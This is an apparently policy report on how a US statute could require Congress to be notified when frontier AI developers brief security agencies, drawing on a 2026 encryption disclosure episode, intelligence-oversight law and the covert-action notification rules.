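# How a statute could require Congress to be told of AI briefings to security agencies

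## What developers tell security agencies, and what Congress must be told today

Congressional oversight of intelligence is the US Congress's supervision of the executive branch's spying, codebreaking and secret operations abroad. Most of this supervision is secret because most of the work is. Agencies report to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, whose members question officials behind closed doors. The National Security Act of 1947, which Congress has amended many times, contains the reporting rules. These rules are best suited to secrets that the government created or collected itself.

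Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now tell officials what their unreleased models can do and how fast their research is moving. In this report, an AI briefing is any written or oral communication in which a frontier developer gives a security agency non-public information of this kind. A security agency is an intelligence agency, or a defence or law-enforcement body with an intelligence function. Congress has passed no statute written for AI briefings, so whether it must be told of one depends on general language it drafted decades before these companies existed.

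### The encryption disclosures of 2026

The clearest public example concerns encryption. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone outside government knew, impractical to solve. Someone who finds a much faster way to solve one of these problems weakens every system that depends on that problem.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, for the news outlet Axios, that the Trump administration and the developers began private talks on the subject in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, and CAISI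 is the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The administration asked them to pause this work, but the timing is uncertain. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic paused in October and Google and OpenAI in November. The same article places the order to halt just before the public warning of 2 December, which is consistent with those earlier pauses only if a firmer order followed an initial request. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company complied.

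The public part of the episode lasted less than a week. On 2 December NSA officials advised the owners of national security systems, the government networks that hold classified information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand a future quantum computer. The officials attributed the urgency to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that eight technology companies endorsed the advice that day, and that the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office added that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Two days earlier Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on post-quantum methods, and many people confused the two stories.

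On 5 December the two main developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, confirmed their part in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies said they had "promptly reported" them to the government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said that they would not publish exact discovery timelines. This limits oversight, because the public account is no more precise than "since summer", and outsiders cannot work out how long the government held the information before it warned the public.

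VandeHei also makes the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, though one he seems to approve of. His report names no models, dates or legal authority, so a drafter should treat it as one journalist's account of a practice of unknown scale. The administration has restricted at least one model. In June it limited the export of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and some NSA analysts lost access as a result, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). It is unknown whether VandeHei counts Mythos 5 among the "several models".

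Neither VandeHei's report nor the joint statement mentions whether Congress was told, and news coverage up to 7 December contains no account of a briefing to either intelligence committee. This does not show that the executive kept Congress out. Committees receive classified briefings in closed session and often never acknowledge them, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a committee was fully briefed in July or heard nothing until December.

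Some other recipients have identified themselves. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, posted that it had received a briefing. The NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). So by early December an outsider could establish that a private company and an allied government knew, but not whether the committees that supervise the NSA did.

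### The channels a briefing can take

Neither VandeHei nor the joint statement ties the encryption talks to a particular legal instrument. The administration had created several by the end of September, but a developer could also ask for a meeting without using one.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that shares a model two days before launch, or never shares it, breaks no rule. The order also ties sharing to a release date, but a company can learn something alarming from a model months before it plans to release it, or from one it never releases. The encryption findings, for example, came from models that their makers were still testing. A statement about the pace of research ("our models now do a third of this work") need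 not involve sharing a model.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) followed three days later. Such a memorandum is a presidential instruction that binds agencies, but it is not a law and cannot override one. NSPM-11 provides for partnerships between agencies and the AI industry, where much informal disclosure is likely to happen. It has a classified annex. It also requires reports on waivers to assistants to the President, but the public text does not provide for any report to Congress.

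That omission may not mean much, because presidents write these memoranda to run the executive branch and have little reason to restate duties to Congress that already exist in statute. The annex may also contain reporting rules that the public cannot see. Still, the waiver reports show that the drafters wanted a written record when an agency departs from the policy, and they chose to send it to people inside the White House. To get those reports, the committees will have to rely on the general statutes or ask for them.

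The third instrument is the White House accord of 29 September, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with the President. "What's In A Name?" (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) gives its full title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord carries political weight. Caputo and colleagues report that on 5 December Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the administration's AI task force, cited it when calling on the companies to act responsibly. Such a commitment can bring the government more information, but it cannot oblige the government to pass any of it on.

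The NSA also learns about AI models through ordinary business, since it is a customer as well as a watchdog. Defense One (2026) reported in August that the agency was already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos under exceptions to the company's usual terms, even while the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court over restrictions on military use. A supplier that supports a classified customer will talk to it about what the next model can do, and no one needs to label that conversation a disclosure.

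Briefings to security agencies may soon become less voluntary. According to the Reuters report that Wheatley relays, the NSA is considering requiring researchers in private companies to hold security clearances before they continue AI work on cryptography, and it wants a first look at new codebreaking discoveries. Security experts quoted there doubt that the plan can work, partly because the companies employ researchers from all over the world. If it did go ahead, companies would have to brief the agency on this one subject, but the general law would still determine whether Congress had to be told.

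### Who sits on the committees, and what classification does

The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, after investigations had exposed years of abuses by the agencies. Party leaders choose the members. Each chamber reserves some seats for members of its committees on appropriations, armed services, foreign affairs and the judiciary, so that the main committees with a stake in intelligence are represented. Together the two panels include roughly forty of the 535 members of Congress. In the Senate, the minority party supplies a vice chairman instead of a ranking member. *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026) shows Mark Warner, a Democrat, in that post in November.

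Members of Congress need no security clearance, though their staff do. Members have access to classified information because they were elected, subject to the rules of their chamber. Those who sit on other committees ordinarily do not see what the intelligence committees see. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the commerce and science committees oversee it. The same findings can therefore reach both CAISI and an intelligence agency, which are overseen by different committees, and only the intelligence committees routinely handle secrets.

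Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. They may classify it as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on the damage that disclosure could do. The order also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

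An NSA memorandum about an AI developer's discovery can be top secret from the moment an analyst writes it, but the developer's own lab notes do not become classified merely because their contents are dangerous. Outside special regimes, such as the one for nuclear weapons data, a company that has told the NSA something about its own model usually remains free to tell a senator the same thing. A contract, a secrecy agreement or the wish to stay on good terms with the agency may still stop it. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details of the encryption findings are sworn to secrecy, and those who talk risk losing access to further information. Such pressure can keep people quiet whether or not the information is classified.

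### The duties that already exist

Two neighbouring sections of the US Code contain the general rule. One of them, 50 U.S.C. 3091, requires the President to ensure that the intelligence committees are kept "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including any significant anticipated activity. Congress used the same phrase in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, when it wanted a small joint committee to keep up with a secret and fast-moving technology. Section 3091 gives the committees no veto, so an agency need not wait for their approval.

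The companion section, 50 U.S.C. 3092, puts the duty on the Director of National Intelligence and on the head of every department or agency involved in intelligence activities. They must do two things:

- keep the committees fully and currently informed of all intelligence activities that their agencies carry out, are responsible for or have others carry out for them, including significant anticipated activities and significant intelligence failures;
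- hand over any information about intelligence activities in their custody or control that either committee requests for its work.

An agency's report of a significant anticipated activity or a significant failure must be in writing, give the pertinent facts, and explain why the matter is significant. Covert actions, meaning operations to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US role, follow a separate and stricter procedure.

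Neither section sets a deadline in days. "Currently" implies some promptness, but an agency that waits six weeks to understand a technical claim before reporting it can say with some justification that it was being careful. The duty in section 3092 also applies only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods or "other exceptionally sensitive matters". Executive branch lawyers can read that as room to delay a report or to narrow its audience. But under section 3091, nothing in the Act authorises anyone to withhold information from the committees on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorised disclosure. The natural way to reconcile the two provisions is that sensitivity can affect how an agency reports, and perhaps how soon, but not whether it reports.

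A narrower statute comes close to covering the encryption case. Since 2019, it has required yearly reports to the intelligence committees on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the government uses to decide whether to reveal a software flaw it has found or keep it for spying. Soghoian argues that this process probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If that is right, the reports would not include these findings. Even if they did, a yearly report would be slow for a matter that went from private talks to a public warning within about half a year.

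### Is receiving a briefing an "intelligence activity"?

The reporting duties in sections 3091 and 3092 depend on the term "intelligence activities," which Congress never fully defined. Section 3091 provides only that the term includes covert actions and financial intelligence activities. An NSA lawyer deciding whether the committees must be told about a developer's briefing therefore has to consult other materials.

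Receiving such a briefing is arguably an intelligence activity under Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that assigns the intelligence agencies their jobs. The order defines intelligence activities as everything those agencies are authorised to do under it. It makes the director of the NSA the national manager for the security of classified government systems, and that job seems plainly to include receiving a warning that some widely used cryptography is weak and working out what it means for those systems. The briefing also bears on the NSA's codebreaking mission, because a flaw that exposes American traffic exposes foreign traffic as well, giving the agency a possible means of collection. An outsider cannot tell which use the agency has in mind. Soghoian told Reuters, in a remark that Wheatley quotes, that one never knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". The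 briefing also has a counterintelligence side, since VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

The argument that these briefings are not intelligence activities is at least as strong on the text. The National Security Act, in 50 U.S.C. 3003, defines "intelligence" as foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Foreign intelligence is information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations or persons, or about international terrorism. An American company describing its own model provides no such information. The definition in Executive Order 12333 applies to the order, and a President's definition does not control a statute. The briefing may not be an "activity" either, since the company volunteered the information and the agency listened. Agencies hear from suppliers every day, and if each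 meeting were an intelligence activity, the duty to report all of them would overwhelm the committees. A lawyer on this side would add that CISA, a civilian agency, also protects networks as a security function, without its work being called intelligence.

The first reading is probably the better one for the encryption disclosures. Codebreaking is central to the NSA's work, and it would be odd if a discovery that may change which codes it can break fell outside its intelligence activities merely because it came by invitation. The matter would also count as significant under Intelligence Community Directive 112, which sets out how agencies should notify Congress. One of the directive's tests for a significant anticipated activity is whether officials expect it to have a major impact on important national security interests. On this reading, the duty to tell Congress arose in the summer, or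 whenever the NSA understood what it had heard.

Whether the episode was also a "significant intelligence failure" depends on whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, a question that Soghoian raises and no outsider can answer. If it did, that knowledge came from its own codebreaking, and the committees should have heard about it long before any AI company contacted the agency. If it did not, private companies had overtaken the agency in its own speciality. That is surely worth a committee's time, but being second to a mathematical discovery seems unlike the failures that Directive 112 is aimed at, such as compromised secrets, broken collection systems and badly mistaken analysis.

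What the agency does after a briefing may be easier to classify than the briefing itself. A plan to exploit the weakness against a foreign target would clearly be an anticipated intelligence activity, as would an assessment of how close China is to the same result. A request that a company stop a line of research or hold back a model is much harder to classify because it resembles regulation. Neither section was written to cover regulation by an intelligence agency, let alone by the White House acting on that agency's advice. The decisions the administration reportedly made to reject or pull back models could therefore fall outside the reporting duty, even if the briefings that prompted them fell within it.

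The second reading is more plausible when a briefing has less to do with codes. Suppose a developer tells the NSA that its models now do most of its research and that it expects the next generation in three months instead of nine. Because this involves no foreign person, intercepted message or flaw in a classified network, an agency lawyer could conclude in good faith that sections 3091 and 3092 do not apply. If the developer gives the same briefing only to CAISI, which is not an intelligence agency, that conclusion is almost certain. The committees could still ask for the information, but they would first have to know that the briefing had taken place. Section 3092 also entitles them only to material about intelligence activities, so the same argument would arise again.

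## How the covert-action rules work, and where the analogy fails

The general reporting duties depend on an undefined term and set no deadline. Congress wrote much more precise rules for covert action in 50 U.S.C. 3093 (*Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*), and a drafter looking for a model will probably start with them.

Under the section's definition, secretly paying a foreign newspaper to campaign against a treaty would count as covert action, because the payment is meant to influence politics abroad without revealing the US role. Paying the newspaper's editor for information would not count, because the definition excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. It also excludes traditional counterintelligence, diplomacy, military activity and law enforcement.

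### The finding

Before the newspaper gets any money, the President must determine that the payments are necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and are important to national security. The document that records this determination is called a finding. It has to meet five conditions:

- It is in writing. If there is no time for that, an official records the President's decision on the spot and turns the record into a finding within 48 hours.
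- It does not authorise anything that has already happened, apart from what the 48-hour allowance covers.
- It names every agency that will pay for the action or take a significant part in it.
- It states whether the government expects to use an outside party, such as a foreign government, in a significant role.
- It authorises nothing that would violate the Constitution or a statute.

A neighbouring provision, 50 U.S.C. 3094(c), forbids every agency to spend money on a covert action until the President has issued the finding. An official who pays the newspaper without a finding has therefore broken a spending law, so the finding matters inside the government as well as to Congress.

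The 48-hour limit applies only to writing the finding. Section 3093 contains no deadline in hours or days for telling Congress.

### Who hears of it, and when

Normally the President reports the finding in writing to both intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it, and before the action begins.

The President may tell fewer people if that is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The finding then goes to the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. They must still receive it before the action begins. The President must give written reasons for the restriction, tell the other committee members that the eight have received a finding, and describe it to them in general terms.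 Within 180 days, the President must either open the finding to all members of the committees or send the eight a new statement of reasons. Each new statement starts another 180 days, and the section does not limit the number of renewals.

Under the same section, a President who tells no one in advance must "fully inform" both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the lack of prior notice. The Justice Department concluded in 1986 that this wording left the timing almost entirely to the President.

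Restricted notice is easy to confuse with late notice. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), from the Congressional Research Service, the office that does research for members of Congress, treats the "timely fashion" duty as if it applied whenever the President tells only the eight. Under the statute, it applies when the President has told neither the committees nor the eight beforehand. An older report from the same office, *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, distinguishes the two and notes that a President who skips prior notice seems to lose the option of telling only the eight, and has to inform the full committees. But it says the renewed 180-day statement goes to every committee member, when the statute sends it only to the eight. If specialists misread the section this way, an AI statute should probably be shorter and plainer.

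After the first notice, the President must give Congress a new written notice, on the same terms, of any significant change to the action or significant new undertaking under the same finding. In deciding what is significant, the President must consider factors such as the risk to life, the need for wider authority, the cost, and the damage to diplomatic relations if the activity became public. If the newspaper payments grew into support for a militia, the President would ordinarily have to notify Congress before the support began. The President must also keep a record of which members received notice and on what date.

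Congress cannot veto a covert action under these rules, but it can make one harder to continue. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) quotes L. Britt Snider, a former CIA inspector general, as saying that if the committees have concerns about an operation, "an administration would have to think twice about proceeding with it as planned". Snider's reasons are that an operation lasting more than a year needs the committees' support for its funding, and that if it ends in disaster, the administration will want Congress to have supported it.

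### How Congress arrived at these rules

Congress built up section 3093 over four decades, mostly after learning of activities too late. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action* traces the first step to 1974, when revelations about secret military operations in Southeast Asia led to the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. The amendment barred the CIA from spending appropriated money on a covert action unless the President found the operation important to national security and described it to the appropriate committees "in a timely fashion". Six committees qualified. Congress did not define "timely", and it has disputed the meaning with presidents ever since.

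In 1980 President Carter sent a military force to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the intelligence committees, and the mission failed. Most members accepted the need for secrecy. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". A law passed later that year limited covert-action reports to the two intelligence committees, both created after 1974, and set out procedures for prior notice. It also gave presidents the option of notifying only a smaller group, the Gang of Eight.

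The sponsors of the 1980 law expected that presidents would rarely limit notice to the eight leaders. They also expected the leaders to decide when to inform the full committees, under procedures that the committees would write. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service could find no such general procedures in the committees' rules. If a drafter leaves a hard question to later procedures, those procedures may never be written.

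The largest failure was the Iran-Contra affair. According to the U.S. Congress' *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), President Reagan, hoping to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon, let Israel ship 504 anti-tank missiles to Iran in August and September 1985 without signing a finding. Eighteen anti-aircraft missiles followed in November, and in early December Reagan signed a finding meant to authorise that shipment retroactively. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, destroyed this finding a year later because, he testified, its disclosure would have embarrassed the President politically. On 17 January 1986 Reagan signed a new finding for direct American sales. White House staff sent part of the profits to the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom Congress had stopped funding.

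On Poindexter's advice, the President did not tell Congress. The Lebanese magazine Ash Shiraa exposed the arms sales on 3 November 1986, more than nine months after the January finding, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). Before the exposure, the CIA director, William Casey, had agreed with the leaders of the Senate committee to give prior notice whenever an ongoing operation was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time. They reportedly reached this agreement several months after Reagan signed the Iran finding, according to the Congressional Research Service, so Casey was negotiating better disclosure while concealing the kind of operation the senators wanted to hear about. Informal promises like this are weak when the recipients cannot tell what is missing.

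Better drafting would not have prevented all of this, because the law already required timely notice and officials ignored it. Still, the investigating committees proposed a long list of repairs. Congress enacted many of them in 1991, including written findings, a rule covering every agency instead of only the CIA, and a ban on using a finding to override a statute. But three of their proposals are missing from section 3093:

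- an outer limit of 48 hours for telling Congress;
- automatic expiry of each finding after a year unless the President certified that it was still in the national interest;
- a definition of covert action that included asking a foreign country or a private citizen to carry one out.

The Senate passed a 48-hour limit in 1988, but the House never voted on it. In 1990 Congress passed a bill that covered requests to foreign governments and private citizens, and its accompanying report called for late notice "within a few days". President George H. W. Bush refused to sign it, becoming the first president to veto an intelligence authorisation bill, according to Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*. Congress dropped the clause on requests and put its view of "timely" in new report language. Bush signed the nearly identical bill on 14 August 1991, but said its wording on timely notice did not substantively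 change existing law.

An AI statute would need a firm deadline and a rule about requests to private parties more than almost anything else in section 3093. The executive fought hardest over those two points, and a drafter should expect the same resistance today.

The 2010 amendments came out of years of complaints to Congress that presidents overused the Gang of Eight procedure and that the eight could not take notes, consult their own counsel or talk to committee colleagues. The House committee voted to let the intelligence committees control access, and the White House threatened a veto. Congress settled for the Senate's milder version, which added the 180-day review, the general description for other members, and the requirement to put reasons and changes in writing. It also gave the committees an explicit right to ask for the legal basis of a covert action.

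It is uncertain how well these rules work. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service found that the historical record left basic questions open, including whether presidents had limited Gang of Eight notices to highly sensitive cases and whether they had given the required reasons. The case for copying section 3093 therefore rests more on its design than on proof that presidents obey it.

### Why an AI briefing is not a finding

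The covert-action rules are designed for a President who decides to do something and can tell Congress before doing it. When the developers briefed the NSA on their encryption research in the summer of 2026, nobody in the government had decided anything yet. The later request to pause that research was a government decision, so it resembles a presidential finding much more closely than the briefing does.

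| | Covert action | AI briefing | Request to pause work or hold back a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The President | A private company | An agency or the White House |
| Where | Abroad | Usually in the United States | Usually in the United States |
| When it starts | When the government chooses | When the company decides to talk | When the government asks |
| Signature | The President's | None | No general requirement |
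| Notice beforehand | Possible | Not possible for the contents | Possible, except in an emergency |
| Spending rule | No money without a finding | No equivalent | No equivalent |

A statute on AI briefings cannot keep the rule of prior notice, because an agency may know that a company is coming in on Thursday but not what it will disclose. Any useful notice will come after the briefing, and under section 3093 such notice goes to the full committees. The President may restrict notice to eight members of Congress, the Gang of Eight, only by telling them in advance. A drafter could still offer a Gang of Eight option for AI briefings, but it would let the President restrict the audience without meeting Congress's condition of prior notice.

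The statute also has to drop the requirement that the President sign. The signature exists so that the President answers for the decision, which mattered in 1987, when Poindexter testified that he had shielded Reagan from knowledge of the diversion to the Contras. When an agency receives a briefing, the President has made no decision to answer for. The briefing may not reach the White House for weeks, and waiting for the President's signature before telling Congress would add delay for little benefit. The head of the agency that received the briefing should sign instead, because that person can certify what the company disclosed and when.

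Ashley Deeks's *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023) proposed a statute modelled on section 3093 for the government's own use of high-risk AI. The President would sign an "AI Determination" that described the tool, named the agencies allowed to use it, and concluded that its use was lawful, necessary for national security and worth the risk. Congressional committees would be told of the determination soon afterwards. If presidential approval proved too slow, Deeks would let Cabinet-level officials sign instead.

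Deeks was writing about tools that the government chooses to deploy, and the analogy with covert action holds well for those. For briefings, a more modest suggestion in the same author's Just Security essay is closer to what a drafter needs. *The Double Black Box* argues that if Congress cannot agree on a full framework, it should at least pass a simple duty to report on national security uses of AI. A duty to report briefings would be just as simple, because a briefing involves no decision to justify.

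The spending rule is harder to replace. An agency cannot lawfully fund a covert action without a presidential finding, so its own lawyers and accountants have a reason to insist on one. Listening to a company costs almost nothing, and Congress can hardly forbid officials to hear a warning until the paperwork is complete. A statute on AI briefings would need some other way to make agencies comply.

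Faiza Patel's *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025) raises a more basic objection to Deeks's approach. Notification rules of this kind depend on separate, identifiable actions, while an AI system that supports commanders may run around the clock. Patel is discussing government systems, but the problem is at least as great for the pace of a company's research, which changes a little every week. Requiring notice of briefings partly avoids the problem, because a meeting happens on a specific date even when the progress discussed is gradual. This works less well when the agency is a developer's customer and the developer's engineers talk to officials every day. Requiring a notice for each conversation would overwhelm the committees, but a rule limited to formal meetings would be easy to avoid.

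### What a drafter can keep

Several parts of section 3093 do not depend on a presidential decision. The most useful is the requirement for a written record. A signed and dated record of each significant briefing, naming the company and the responsible official, would show how long the government held the information before it warned anyone, which is unclear from public accounts of the encryption episode. Naming the company would also let a committee question the developer directly. Section 3093 requires a finding to state only *whether* an outside party will take part. The Iran-Contra committees wanted Congress to learn who the party was, and their version is the better one to copy for AI briefings.

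The conditions on restricted access are also worth keeping, because the alternative is a custom with fewer safeguards. For sensitive matters other than covert action, agencies sometimes brief only the leaders of the two intelligence committees, known as the Gang of Four. The Congressional Research Service reports that neither statute nor the committees' rules provide for this, and observers have described such briefings as oral and often cursory. If Congress writes no rule, an agency could follow this custom for an AI briefing without giving written reasons, telling the other members that anything had happened, or reviewing the restriction later.

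A drafter could tighten the conditions by borrowing from the report that accompanied the 1991 law. Under that report, presidents were supposed to reserve Gang of Eight notice for covert actions of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life", and the executive branch was expected to restrict knowledge among its own officials to the same degree. The second expectation is easy to turn into a test. By early December 2026, Cloudflare and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had both received briefings on the encryption findings, so it would have been hard to argue that most members of the intelligence committees could not be told.

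The 180-day review is too slow for this subject. If the administration had told only the eight leaders about the encryption research on 1 July, the first review would have been due on 28 December, almost four weeks after the NSA's public warning. Section 3093 would have allowed the administration to tell all members sooner, but would not have required it.

The statute could keep the duty to report changes, using different criteria. Loss of life and diplomatic damage are sensible tests for a secret operation abroad, but they are of little use for deciding which research developments to report. In the encryption case, the public accounts describe unexpectedly fast progress in the summer and confirmed weaknesses in December. A committee told only about the summer's progress would have had badly outdated information by the time it read about the weaknesses in the newspapers.

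### When the government asks a developer to stop

VandeHei reports a request to pause encryption research and decisions to reject or pull back models. Each involves a government decision, an official who made it, and a date it took effect, so most of section 3093 could be adapted to them with little change. As written, the section almost certainly does not apply. The request goes to an American company, and if its purpose is to keep China from stealing the research, a government lawyer can call it traditional counterintelligence, which the definition of covert action excludes.

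The best-documented decision of this kind is the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which covered its general-use model Fable 5 as well as Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), the Commerce Department told the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, and reportedly gave it as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Global access to Fable 5 returned nineteen days later, after private negotiations.

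The think tank's article proposes that the executive branch make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it orders a company to suspend public access to a model. The executive branch would send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. Although the article cites sanctions and foreign investment law as its models, two of the proposal's three elements, the 48-hour limit and automatic expiry, closely resemble the Iran-Contra recommendations that were left out of section 3093.

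Such a finding should also state the legal basis. War on the Rocks reports that an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded any statutory authority it could rest on. A rule copied from section 3093 would let the committees demand the government's legal reasoning without waiting for a lawsuit. If the government had only made a request, it might answer that it needs no authority to ask, but the committees would still learn of the request.

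A statute should cover requests as well as orders. A senior White House official told Politico, as quoted by the Atlantic Council, that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If Anthropic had agreed during those hours, there would have been no order to report. Under a law limited to formal orders, Congress would therefore learn only about the companies that resisted. The executive may object, as it did in 1990, but the clause Bush rejected would have made each covered request a covert action requiring a presidential finding. Notifying Congress that an agency has asked a company to stop would be a much smaller burden.

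Prior notice is realistic for some of these decisions. The encryption talks began in the summer and Anthropic reportedly paused in October, so the administration probably had time to tell the committees before it asked for the pause. In the Fable 5 case, the administration moved within hours, so a statute would need an emergency exception like the one in section 3093, preferably with a fixed deadline in place of "timely".

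## Choosing what triggers notice and who must give it

An AI briefing produces no signed finding to start the duty to tell Congress. A statute therefore has to name the event that starts the duty (the trigger) and the person who must then give notice.

A statute could require notice when an agency receives information, when an official asks a developer to do something, on a set date, or when a model or research programme crosses a capability threshold. Each trigger is fairly easy to get around on its own, so a workable statute will probably combine several.

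### Receiving information

The most direct trigger is the briefing itself. A drafter could write:

> The head of a department or agency shall notify the congressional intelligence committees when any of its personnel receive, in any form and from any source, significant non-public information about the capabilities of a frontier developer's models or the pace of the developer's research.

This would have required notice of the encryption talks in the summer of 2026, before the government had decided how to respond. It would also end the argument about whether listening to a company is an "intelligence activity", because the duty would no longer depend on that term. But it would not cover anything the developer keeps to itself.

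The wording has to be broad because narrower versions are easy to avoid. If the duty covered only documents, participants would soon stop bringing slides, so the sentence covers information "in any form", and an agency would have to write its own record of an oral briefing. If the duty covered only security agencies, a developer could brief a civilian office instead. In the encryption case, the companies told both the NSA and CAISI, but if they had told only CAISI, a law limited to security agencies would not have required notice to Congress.

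An outside evaluator could also pass the information to an agency. A 1991 law on missing service members requires agencies to give the intelligence committees, on request, relevant information held by any "person paid by" the agency, according to a note in the U.S. Code. That phrase would cover a contractor but not METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR accepts no payment for its work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026), although developers give it access to their models. It also has regular contact with government through an AI safety consortium run by the Commerce Department's standards institute. There is no sign that a developer has used METR to avoid a reporting rule, but the words "from any source" would prevent it.

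Splitting a disclosure is harder to prevent. A developer could describe one result over five meetings, none of them significant alone, and the officials at the fifth may not know about the first four. The statute can require agencies to treat all communications about the same model or line of research within 90 days as one, but that works only if someone keeps a list of those communications.

"Significant" is the weakest word in the sentence because the agency decides what it means. A list of factors, like the one section 3093 uses for changes to a covert action, would narrow that discretion. The most useful factors would be actions the agency has taken: changing its own plans, restricting circulation of the information among its staff, or passing it to another government or company.

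### Asking a developer to stop or change something

A request by an official is easier to identify, because the official knows when he or she is making one:

> The President shall ensure that the congressional intelligence committees receive notice whenever an executive branch official asks or directs a frontier developer, in person or through someone else, to pause research, withhold or alter a model, or keep information secret.

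The sentence covers the whole executive branch because VandeHei attributes the request to pause encryption work to "the Trump administration" without naming an agency. It also refers to secrecy rather than classification, because the government often has no power to classify a company's own research but can still ask the company to keep it secret.

This trigger would have applied to the pause and to whatever lies behind VandeHei's report of rejected models, but Congress would have learned of them late. If Anthropic paused in October, as Reuters reported, a committee told only of requests could have missed months of warnings. It would also hear nothing when an agency likes what it has learned. For example, an agency that hopes to use a new codebreaking method against a foreign target has no reason to ask the inventor to change anything.

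Officials can avoid the trigger by hinting. One might describe the danger of Chinese theft and mention that the agency would be more comfortable if the work slowed down. The company might then pause, nominally by choice. The statute could therefore also require notice when a developer pauses work or withholds a model after discussing the risk with an official. Some of those pauses would have happened anyway, but a few unnecessary notices would be acceptable.

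### Reporting on a fixed date

A calendar trigger needs no judgement about what matters:

> Within 15 days of the end of each quarter, the Director of National Intelligence shall give the congressional intelligence committees a list of all communications and requests covered by this Act, or certify that there were none.

The list deals with disclosures split across several meetings, since a reader can see together, say, five meetings about one model. It also suits agencies that buy from a developer and talk to its engineers every day. The certificate matters as much as the list, because a committee can later show that a signed statement of no briefings was false.

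A quarterly report is too slow for an emergency, and a briefing that a company gives on the first day of a quarter goes unreported for more than three months. Agencies may also fill the list with vague entries such as "discussed model performance". The report works best as a check on the faster triggers, and each entry should at least name the model or research area, the people present and any action that followed.

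### Crossing a capability threshold

These three triggers all depend on contact between a developer and the government. A threshold is valuable because it can apply to a developer that tells the government nothing, but it is much harder to write. The hardest to write is a threshold for AI research acceleration, the speed-up of AI development that comes from using AI to do the research. A tester can check whether a model can break into a computer network by asking it to try, but the pace of a company's research can be measured only over months, using data that the company controls.

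Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI's acceleration of research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that to meet it, Anthropic must either build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in a single year. For the second, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

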